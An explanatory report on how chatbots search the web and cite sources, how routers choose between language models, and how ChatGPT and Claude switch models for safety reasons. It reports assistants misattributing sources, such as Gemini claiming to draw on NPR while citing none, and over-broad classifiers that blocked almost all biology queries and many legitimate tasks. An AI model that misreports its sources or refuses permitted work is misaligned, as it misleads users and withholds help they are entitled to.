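The model can introduce an error even when every source is right. In August 2026 Full Fact asked chatbots how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Most gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. TRT Haber reported that the fact-checkers traced this figure to a subtraction: Gemini had taken the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 in July. The arithmetic is correct, but the result wrongly includes arrivals on 1 August.

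The last step is to attach the citations. For each one, Claude's tool supplies the page's title and address and up to 150 characters of the cited text. That extract may not support everything in the answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It gives the date and adds that he was born in Petoskey, Michigan. The extract from Wikipedia confirms the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey. The birthplace is correct, but a reader would have to open the article to confirm it.

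Most readers probably won't click through to the links, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they do (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, can begin its answer while it is still using tools and add more findings as they arrive, according to OpenAI. If it starts early, a later search result may contradict a sentence that the user has already read. OpenAI says that when a question needs a web search, the average wait before GPT-6 Instant begins its reply is 44% shorter than with GPT-5.6 Instant. The company also claims that GPT-6 is better at deciding when to search and more reliable at finding information that supports its answer, as Search Engine Journal reported. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* notes that nobody has independently verified OpenAI's evaluations.

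### Filtering pages with code

Web pages contain menus, advertisements and paragraphs on other subjects, which draw the model's attention away from the relevant text. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes and runs code that discards irrelevant content before it reaches the context window. The method applies programmatic tool calling to search, so Claude reads only what its code prints, such as the lines that contain a certain name.

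Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on two benchmarks, with and without filtering. The models had only web tools. In BrowseComp, a model must visit many websites to find a single piece of information that is deliberately hard to find. In DeepsearchQA, it must find all the correct answers to questions that have many.

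Anthropic scores DeepsearchQA with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the returned answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the model returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question has ten correct answers and the model returns eight, six of them correct. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. A model can't get a high F1 by listing everything it finds or by giving only the one answer it is sure of.

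| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepsearchQA (F1) | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepsearchQA (F1) | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

Anthropic summarizes this as an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% matches the average gain in percentage points. The average gain relative to the scores without filtering is about 25%.

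Using fewer input tokens did not always lower the cost. When Anthropic weighted the tokens by price, the cost fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but rose for Opus 4.6. The company says the cost depends on how much code the model has to write, and output tokens are more expensive than input tokens. It advises developers to test the feature on searches typical of their own product.

The gains are large, but both benchmarks consist of hard searches, and questions that a single page can answer leave much less room for improvement. Anthropic, which sells the feature, ran the test.

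### What a filter can throw away

Suppose that the ferry company's page has one line for each sailing and Claude wants the departures from Oban for the week of 30 November. It might write this filter:

```python
for line in page.splitlines():
    if "Oban" in line and "Dec" in line:
        print(line)
```

The filter drops Monday's boats, because Monday is 30 November. It keeps last December's boats if the old timetable is still on the page. It also drops the notice "No late boat on Wednesday", which contains neither of the two words. Claude could easily fix the dates in a second attempt. The notice is harder to keep, because Claude has to write the condition before seeing how cancellations are worded on the page.

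A filter can lose other text for the same reason. If it looks for a name and a number, it can separate the number from its column heading, unit or qualifying footnote. It can miss a passage that uses a synonym or another language. It can also remove the label that identifies a page as satire or advertising, since that label is usually at the top, far from the search terms. Claude then receives an extract with no sign that anything is missing.

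The benchmark scores suggest that filtering removed more distraction than evidence on those questions, but they do not measure how often a filter discarded useful evidence. Developers can look for such losses because Anthropic's software includes the raw search results in its response to the application by default, although a setting added in March 2026 leaves them out. Developers can also turn filtering off and have Claude call the search tool directly.

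### The EBU and BBC study

Journalists carried out the largest independent check of these answers. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, put 30 news questions, translated where necessary, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had not expressed. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

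They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
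| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the overall figure a good deal; the rate for the other three assistants is about 34%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to" a broadcaster whose pages it had not linked. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers.

The study's design may have encouraged this behaviour. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have only claimed to comply. Few people phrase questions this way, so the sourcing figures could be too high for ordinary use. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with assistants for readers and want more control over how assistants use their work. Neither point accounts for the significant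 accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers.

The quality of answers varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, 47% on the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was changing at the time, and 9% on the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Assistants that read the web are therefore least reliable on developing stories, where people most need a search.

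Results had improved somewhat since a smaller test that the BBC ran on its own and published in February 2025. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals fell from 3% in that first test to 0.5% in the international one.

### Tests since then

The EBU (2025) said in a press release about the study that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership-research organization, presented its own replication in January 2026. Markowska (2026), who writes for the organization, reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the replication's results were close to those from other countries.

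Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with the address of at least one article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an article. Another 239 were incomplete and 140 did not work. The remaining 18% were invented or led to something other than a news site, such as a government page or a lobbying group. The article matched the chatbot's summary for 142 links, or 17% of the total. Roy's request was demanding because it required a full address for every item, and one person judged the results.

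In the most recent of these tests, the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions covered British public life, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The main weaknesses were outdated information, missing caveats and inconsistent attribution to sources.

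These results are more encouraging than the EBU's, but the questions, countries and scoring differ, so comparing the two doesn't show an improvement. The ten weeks ended before GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat, so OpenAI's claims about its search are untested here.

### Invented sources, unsupported claims and unreliable pages

Counts of "sourcing problems" mix faults that have different causes and call for different checks.

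An assistant may invent the source. In the EBU study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article. A user can discover a dead link by clicking it, and software can test links before the answer appears. A dead link does not prove that the assistant invented the source, though, because real pages also move.

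A chatbot can also cite a real source that does not support its claim. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that ARD's news programme Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited Tagesschau page contained no such description. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that were in neither of its two sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations". Sometimes only a phrase is unsupported. In Roy's test, ChatGPT wrote that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but the article it summarized mentioned no debate. Automatic link checks miss these errors because the page loads normally. To find them, a person or another language model has to compare the page with the sentence.

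The remaining fault is citing an unreliable page accurately. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column and repeated the column's joke that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. Comparing the answer with the source would not reveal the error, because the column did contain the joke. Perplexity had treated satire as reporting, and the assistant or the reader has to know something about the publication to catch that.

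### Pages that mislead without giving orders

Some web pages contain commands aimed at the model, which a later section covers. Even without commands, a page can distort an answer if it contains a false or one-sided claim and ranks highly in the search results. The model can't observe events directly, so it depends on the retrieved pages and on what it learned in training.

In the clearest case in the EBU study, the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked ChatGPT and Copilot why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, and both cited prvnizpravy.cz. According to ČRo, the Czech army's secret service had identified the site as a spreader of Russian disinformation, and some internet providers blocked it when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EBU does not say that the site put anything false into these two answers, but the case shows that the assistants could select a site with this record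 as a source.

One-sided pages can mislead with true statements. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. Its answer left out the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay so long. Company websites pose a similar problem. Half of Gemini's sources on what Nvidia is famous for came from Nvidia, and the German broadcaster DW thought the answer read like a press release. Yle's journalists complained that the assistants present personal blogs and social media posts next to established news organizations without indicating that their credibility differs.

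These pages were presumably written for people, but website owners now have a commercial reason to write for assistants as well. Search-marketing firms such as DEJAN already study which passages Google's AI Mode selects. That knowledge helps a shop describe its opening hours in a sentence that a model will pick up, but it is equally useful to someone who wants to spread a false claim.

Full Fact found that chatbots resisted well-known falsehoods, which is somewhat reassuring. But those falsehoods are probably the easiest to resist, because many pages refute them and the refutations may have been in the models' training data. A new or obscure claim may appear on only one page, written by the person who made it up.

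Anthropic lets developers give Claude either an allowlist of the only domains it may search or a blocklist of domains it must never use, but not both in one request. A blocklist works only against sites that somebody has already identified. An allowlist is safer, but a general assistant limited to a few hundred approved sites would probably never find a ferry company's timetable.

Asking for good sources in the question is less dependable. When the American broadcaster NPR asked Gemini to use NPR's material, Gemini introduced its answer as "drawing from NPR sources" and listed 11 links, none of them to NPR.

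## How routers choose which language model answers

An assistant's ability to search or write a program depends partly on which language model receives the request. A company such as OpenAI runs several models with very different prices, and using the most expensive one for a simple question, such as the capital of Peru, would waste money. A router is designed to send a request to the expensive model only when the expected improvement in the answer is worth the extra cost.

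### The threshold rule

Take a small model S and a large model L. For a given request, let p(S) and p(L) be the probabilities that each model answers correctly, and c(S) and c(L) the costs of asking them. Let v be the value of a correct answer, in the same units as the costs. The router should choose the large model when

v × [p(L) − p(S)] > c(L) − c(S)

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 10, and a correct answer is worth 100. The large model is then worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 9 percentage points. The router should use it for a question about pension tax if it would raise the chance from 55% to 80%, but not for a question about ferry times if it would raise the chance only from 97% to 98%.

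The rule depends on the difference between the models' chances of answering correctly, so it does not always send a difficult question to the large model. If both models would fail, paying more for the large one gains nothing. The rule can also count waiting time against a model. The router has to estimate these chances before either model has answered, and the company has to decide how much a correct answer is worth.

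### Trying the cheap model first

A *cascade* asks a cheap model first, checks the answer, and asks a more expensive model only if the answer looks unreliable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested this in *FrugalGPT*, using a small scoring model that read each question and answer and estimated how reliable the answer was. If the score fell below a threshold, the question went to the next model. The researchers chose the order of the models and the thresholds using examples with known answers.

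The cascade matched the best single model at 98% lower cost on a set of news headlines about the price of gold, 73% lower on legal texts and 59% lower on reading comprehension. All three tasks have short answers, which are much easier to score than a page of advice.

A cascade costs only slightly more than a router that sends the same requests to the large model. If 20% of requests need the large model, at the prices above, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.0 units per request and the router 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, excluding the cost of scoring and routing. Delay is the bigger drawback because a user with a hard question waits for both models. But the cascade can use the small model's answer to decide whether the large model is needed, which a router has to decide from the question alone.

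### Training on people's preferences

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Each vote supplies a question and a winner. Training adjusts the router until it gives the actual winners as high a probability as possible. For a new question, the router then estimates the probability that the large model's answer would win, and chooses the large model if

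P(L wins) ≥ α

Raising the threshold α sends fewer questions to the large model. The company can therefore set its spending with one number and without retraining.

The best router trained only on votes chose between a large model, GPT-4, and a small one, Mixtral 8x7B. It reached 95% of GPT-4's score on a set of test conversations while sending GPT-4 only 26% of the questions. But on a multiple-choice exam, routers trained this way did little better than choosing a model at random, because few Arena votes concerned such questions. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers to the training data improved the routers considerably.

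### Training on correct tool calls

Training a router on votes suits conversation, where many answers are acceptable. Tool calls leave less room for error, since one wrong argument can make the chatbot sell shares that the user wanted to buy. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained a router for tool calls on correctness instead of votes.

To build Switchcraft, researchers gave about 97,000 requests from five public benchmarks to each of eight language models. For most requests, software compared each model's tool call with a reference call, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of items in a list. Each request therefore got eight labels marking the models' answers as right or wrong. The researchers then trained DistilBERT, a language model with only 67 million parameters, to predict these labels. Switchcraft handles a new request in four steps.

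1. Software packs the user's latest message, a shortened tool list and as much of the earlier conversation as fits into 512 tokens.
2. DistilBERT produces a score for each of the eight models. A calibration step converts the scores into probabilities, so that 0.9 means the same for every model.
3. A second, very small model estimates the chance that all eight will fail. If that chance is high, Switchcraft abstains and returns the request to the assistant, which can ask the user for clarification or try the most expensive model anyway.
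4. Otherwise, Switchcraft picks the cheapest model whose probability of being right clears a threshold, 0.90 in the main version. If none does, it picks the model most likely to be right.

Switchcraft differs slightly from the threshold rule above. It picks the cheapest model that meets a minimum reliability, rather than weighing the gain against the price for each request. It ranks models by what they cost on past requests, because list prices can be misleading. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price of the eight models but cost 23% more per request than GPT-5-nano because it used more tokens.

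On 9,746 test requests from the same benchmarks, the results were as follows.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | $11,330 |
| Always GPT-5.3-chat | 75.6% | $6,620 |
| Always GPT-5-nano | 67.8% | $290 |
| Random choice among the eight | 66.9% | $2,950 |
| Lookup of the ten most similar past requests | 76.5% | $3,000 |
| Switchcraft | 78.3% | $2,750 |
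| Perfect choice, made with hindsight | 85.7% | $400 |

Switchcraft beat the best single model by 2.6 points and cost 59% less. The researchers also report a success rate of 86.4%, a lead of 10.8 points, which counts an abstention as a success when all eight models would have failed. Abstaining is useful in practice, but the single models had no option to abstain, and this credit accounts for 8.1 of the 10.8 points. A simple lookup of similar past requests came within two points of Switchcraft at nearly the same cost.

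Switchcraft also saved money on a sixth benchmark that the researchers had kept out of training. It matched or beat every individual model there and cost one-fifth to one-seventh as much as the strongest ones. However, it caught only 3% of hopeless requests on this benchmark, compared with 57% on the familiar ones. The lookup method did as well as Switchcraft on the new benchmark.

New models can quickly make a router less valuable. The router Switchcraft needs retraining whenever its pool of models changes. GPT-6 Luna, which was not in the pool and ran without a router, scored 4.5 points lower than Switchcraft but cost less than a sixth as much.

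### A small model that manages larger ones

Switchcraft only chooses which model handles each turn of a conversation. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to manage the whole task. This model, Orchestrator-8B, is built on the open model Qwen3-8B and can search the web, run code or call a larger model such as GPT-5. It makes routing decisions as it works and has up to 50 turns to finish a task.

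The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. A failed attempt earns zero. A successful one earns

R = P₁M₁ + P₂M₂ + … + PₙMₙ

Each M is a measurement of the attempt, such as its cost, its duration or how often it used a particular tool. The software rescales each measurement from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts, so the cheapest attempt scores 1 for cost and the most expensive scores 0. Each P is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the user cares about that measurement. During training, the researchers varied the prices and the set of available tools so that the model would not just memorize one good supplier.

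They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many disciplines), FRAMES (a test of factual reasoning) and τ²-bench (the simulated customer-service conversations). The costs below are averages over the first two tests.

| Model in charge | Could it call other models? | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
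| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 with ordinary tools is only two to three points on each test, so its lower cost is more impressive. The lead on τ²-bench is also doubtful, because OpenAI had reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 that Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

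GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini. Before training, Qwen3-8B instead relied heavily on GPT-5. Even a strong model apparently needs to be trained to delegate well.

Orchestrator-8B's scores also depended on which models it could call. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0% when the researchers replaced those models with a set it had never used, which did not include GPT-5. It still beat every other model given the same set.

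### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

The best-known chatbot router came with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in ChatGPT. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The company planned to merge the two models later.

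The launch went badly, though only partly because of the router. OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT the same day, and the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint, according to Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that other users disliked having no control over which model answered. The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of sending costly requests to cheaper models.

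OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. On 12 August it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. VentureBeat reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan to the reasoning model. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an article in The Decoder, summarizes a fuller account by WIRED. Soon after the router launched, Altman had said that it raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24%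 among Plus subscribers. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.

Altman's figures are evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI built the router mainly to push people onto cheaper models, at least for users as a whole. They also show why the router was expensive. For illustration, we can assume that the reasoning model costs ten times as much per request as the fast one, and that the percentages are shares of requests.

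- At 1% reasoning use, the average cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 units.
- At 7%, it is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 10 = 1.63 units.

The average cost rises by about half, even though 93% of requests still go to the cheap model. For Plus subscribers, the same calculation shows the cost nearly doubling, from 1.63 to 3.16 units. Altman's percentages may count users instead of requests, in which case the real increase could be smaller.

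Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the December change as a way to save money. OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Both explanations could be true, since the fast model is cheaper and answers sooner.

### The thinking slider and usage limits

OpenAI removed the rest of the router gradually. In March 2026 it made automatic switching optional for paying users. On 14 September it retired the feature for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for switches for safety reasons, which the next section covers. Business customers kept a setting that lets ChatGPT automatically think longer when a user has selected the fast option.

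Most paying users now choose a level with a slider. In October, before GPT-6.2 arrived, OpenAI listed the levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. GPT-6 Sol handled the first four, which differed in how long it could think, and GPT-6 Astra handled Pro. Plus subscribers could choose levels up to High. Free and Go users had a separate "Think" option, which used the small model they already had.

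Models now do some of the router's work. Since GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, even the Instant version has done a little extra reasoning on harder questions. This avoids switching models, but the model still has to estimate how hard each question is.

ChatGPT also changes models when a user reaches a usage limit. This rule is much simpler than a router's because it depends on how many messages the user has sent, not on the content of the next one. In August 2025, Plus subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before a smaller version took over. In October 2026, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moved automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, a stronger option, could still be available, but they had to select it themselves.

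Quality can drop sharply when a user reaches the usage limit and the chatbot falls back to a smaller model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, and its mini version answered 22%. The mini version gave fewer wrong answers, however, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Searching the web would probably narrow the gap. But someone who has spent all day on a difficult problem is more likely to reach the limit than someone asking for recipes, so the fallback can still happen when the user most needs the stronger model.

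### Why a bad choice is hard to notice

A router trained on users' reactions learns to choose models whose answers users accept. This works well when users can recognize a bad answer, but when they can't, the router may choose the small model too often.

The small model gets the pension question right 55% of the time and the large model 80%. The 25-point gain is well above the 9-point threshold, so the large model should answer. But if users noticed only one in five wrong answers, they would object to 9% of the small model's answers and 4% of the large model's. The measured gain would then be 5 points, which is below the threshold, so a router trained on those complaints would choose the small model.

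Speed makes this worse because users notice a delay immediately. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 after observing that users preferred faster responses. That preference does not show that the faster answers were as accurate as the slower ones.

The GPT-5 router also learned from measured correctness, which should counteract the problem for questions that OpenAI can grade. Grading open-ended answers is uncertain, however. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5's factual accuracy, human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims, although OpenAI thought the grader was more often right when they disagreed. In live traffic, the company normally sees a user's reaction to only one model's answer and does not know how the other model would have done. RouteLLM and Switchcraft could compare models on the same question. A company can do this with live traffic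 by sending a sample of requests to both models, but it then pays for both answers.

Even with good labels, routers make the most mistakes when the choice of model matters most. The Switchcraft router chose wrongly 0.1% of the time when all eight models could handle a request, but 63% of the time when only one could.

The chat window doesn't flag such a mistake, and the small model writes in the same confident style as the large one. Users can set the thinking level themselves with the slider, but before the router was introduced, under 1% of free users' activity involved a reasoning model. A user can also raise the level and ask again to compare the answers, but is unlikely to do so unless the first one looks wrong.

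## Switching models for safety reasons

Companies also switch models when a message looks sensitive or dangerous, even if the user has picked a model. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT messages on emotional subjects to a model it considered more careful. By contrast, since June 2026 Anthropic has moved flagged biology and cybersecurity requests from Claude Fable 5, then the most capable Claude model open to the public, to a weaker model in its Opus series.

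OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different kinds of model because they were addressing different risks. OpenAI wanted one with better judgement for people in distress, who can be harmed by a clumsy answer. Anthropic was concerned with questions such as how to grow a dangerous virus, where a better answer does more harm, so it wanted a less capable model.

### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

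In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, links the change to incidents in which ChatGPT had validated users' delusions, and to a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with it.

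OpenAI began testing this switching in the last weekend of September, and users discovered it before the company explained it. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined conversation data and found that prompts meant for GPT-5's automatic mode were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then replied in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the system switched models only temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

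Under this design, someone could discuss recipes with GPT-4o, mention a parent's death, and go back to recipes. A different model might answer the message about the death, in a different tone and with no on-screen explanation, so a user who didn't suspect a switch would have no reason to ask about it.

Critics objected to how much the system covered. OpenAI had announced a measure for acute distress, but Turley described one for "sensitive and emotional topics", a far larger category. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reported that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch in Lex's tests, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. These tests show that such switches happened, but not how common they were. Paying subscribers also complained that they could not turn the system off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT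 subscribers* quotes one who called the model picker "basically UI theater".

Within a week, OpenAI changed which model received messages showing signs of distress. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October describe an update that let GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, handle these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. ChatGPT then sent them to GPT-5 Instant, because it answered sooner, if the user had selected automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits the update, on which more than 170 mental health experts advised, with reducing responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. If that figure is right, training the default model achieved most of what the switch was meant to do, without changing the chatbot's voice mid-conversation.

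OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where suicide, self-harm or violence is a concern. With these updates, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in test cases about suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases about harming others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still responds badly.

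ChatGPT still switches models for safety reasons, even for the subscribers who now set the thinking level themselves. But in February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant, which ChatGPT had used for these switches, and its model notes up to August do not name a newer model for this purpose.

OpenAI also used the opposite design for GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model of February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Organizations that use OpenAI's models in their own software can temporarily lose access if their traffic looks suspicious, and their requests then return an error.

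### How Claude's fallback works

Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations and with fewer safeguards. The difference is a set of safety classifiers, smaller AI models that flag requests in restricted categories. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in the company's own apps.

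1. The user sends a message with Fable selected.
2. The classifiers check the message and everything else the model reads, including its memory of the user, uploaded files, material from connected services and web search results.
3. If a classifier flags something, it blocks Fable's response. This can happen before Fable has written anything or partway through the answer.
4. Claude runs the blocked request again on an Opus model, in the same conversation.
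5. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
6. The model picker stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The flagged text is still in the conversation, so it may trigger another switch.

Because of step 2, a user can cause a switch without typing anything sensitive. For example, if someone uploads a long hospital report and asks for a summary, a toxicology appendix they never opened could move the whole request to Opus.

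Users can turn automatic switching off. If a message is then blocked, the conversation pauses, and they can send the same message to a weaker model. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may block it too.

Anthropic trains these classifiers from a written set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a probe for Opus 5 that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a request) and passes on whatever it flags.

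Newer Opus models now have their own fallback models, which are listed in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Selected model | Restricted biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Some work on building advanced language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

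Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model, are a separate category that Opus 5 and 5.5 block outright.

### The API and sessions with several agents

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software send it requests, do not get the switch automatically. In the version available at launch, the API returns a blocked request with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The response also has the status code 200, which means success in web software, so an application that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as a finished answer.

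A developer can get an answer from Opus instead by adding a fallback model to the request. Every request needs this setting, including those from a "regenerate" button, because it can't be turned on for a whole account. If Opus is overloaded, the application still receives a refusal, along with the name of the model to try.

One answer can come from two models. When a classifier blocks Fable halfway through, the API keeps the text so far, adds a marker, and Opus continues the answer. Later turns can go straight to Opus without a marker, so the reliable record is a usage field that lists the model behind each attempt. Anthropic's own apps show users a notice and label, but developers using the API have to read that field and decide whether to tell the user.

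Each agent in a multi-agent session sends its own requests, and a block applies to one request, so only the agent whose request was blocked moves to Opus. The other agents stay on their current model.

Suppose Claude splits a report on a new malaria drug among three agents, which cover the molecule, the clinical trials and the market. The first agent could trigger the biology classifier and continue on Opus while the other two stay on Fable. Switching all three would weaken the other two agents' work, which no classifier had flagged. But if only the first switches, the weaker model writes the section on the molecule, which most readers are least able to check, and the developer must inspect each agent's usage record to find out which model it used.

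### How often Claude switches

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could vary widely between users. For example, if biologists accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of their sessions but no others triggered a fallback, the average would be 4%.

Independent testers saw much higher rates on technical work, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks with checkable results. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

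Anthropic had intended the biology classifier to be this broad. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable can now help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. It still hands over queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research.

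The 85% is a reduction in fallbacks of every kind, so 1,000 of them would become 150. It does not measure how many of those 150 are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. A classifier that starts by blocking almost everything also makes many mistakes that are easy to remove. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends).

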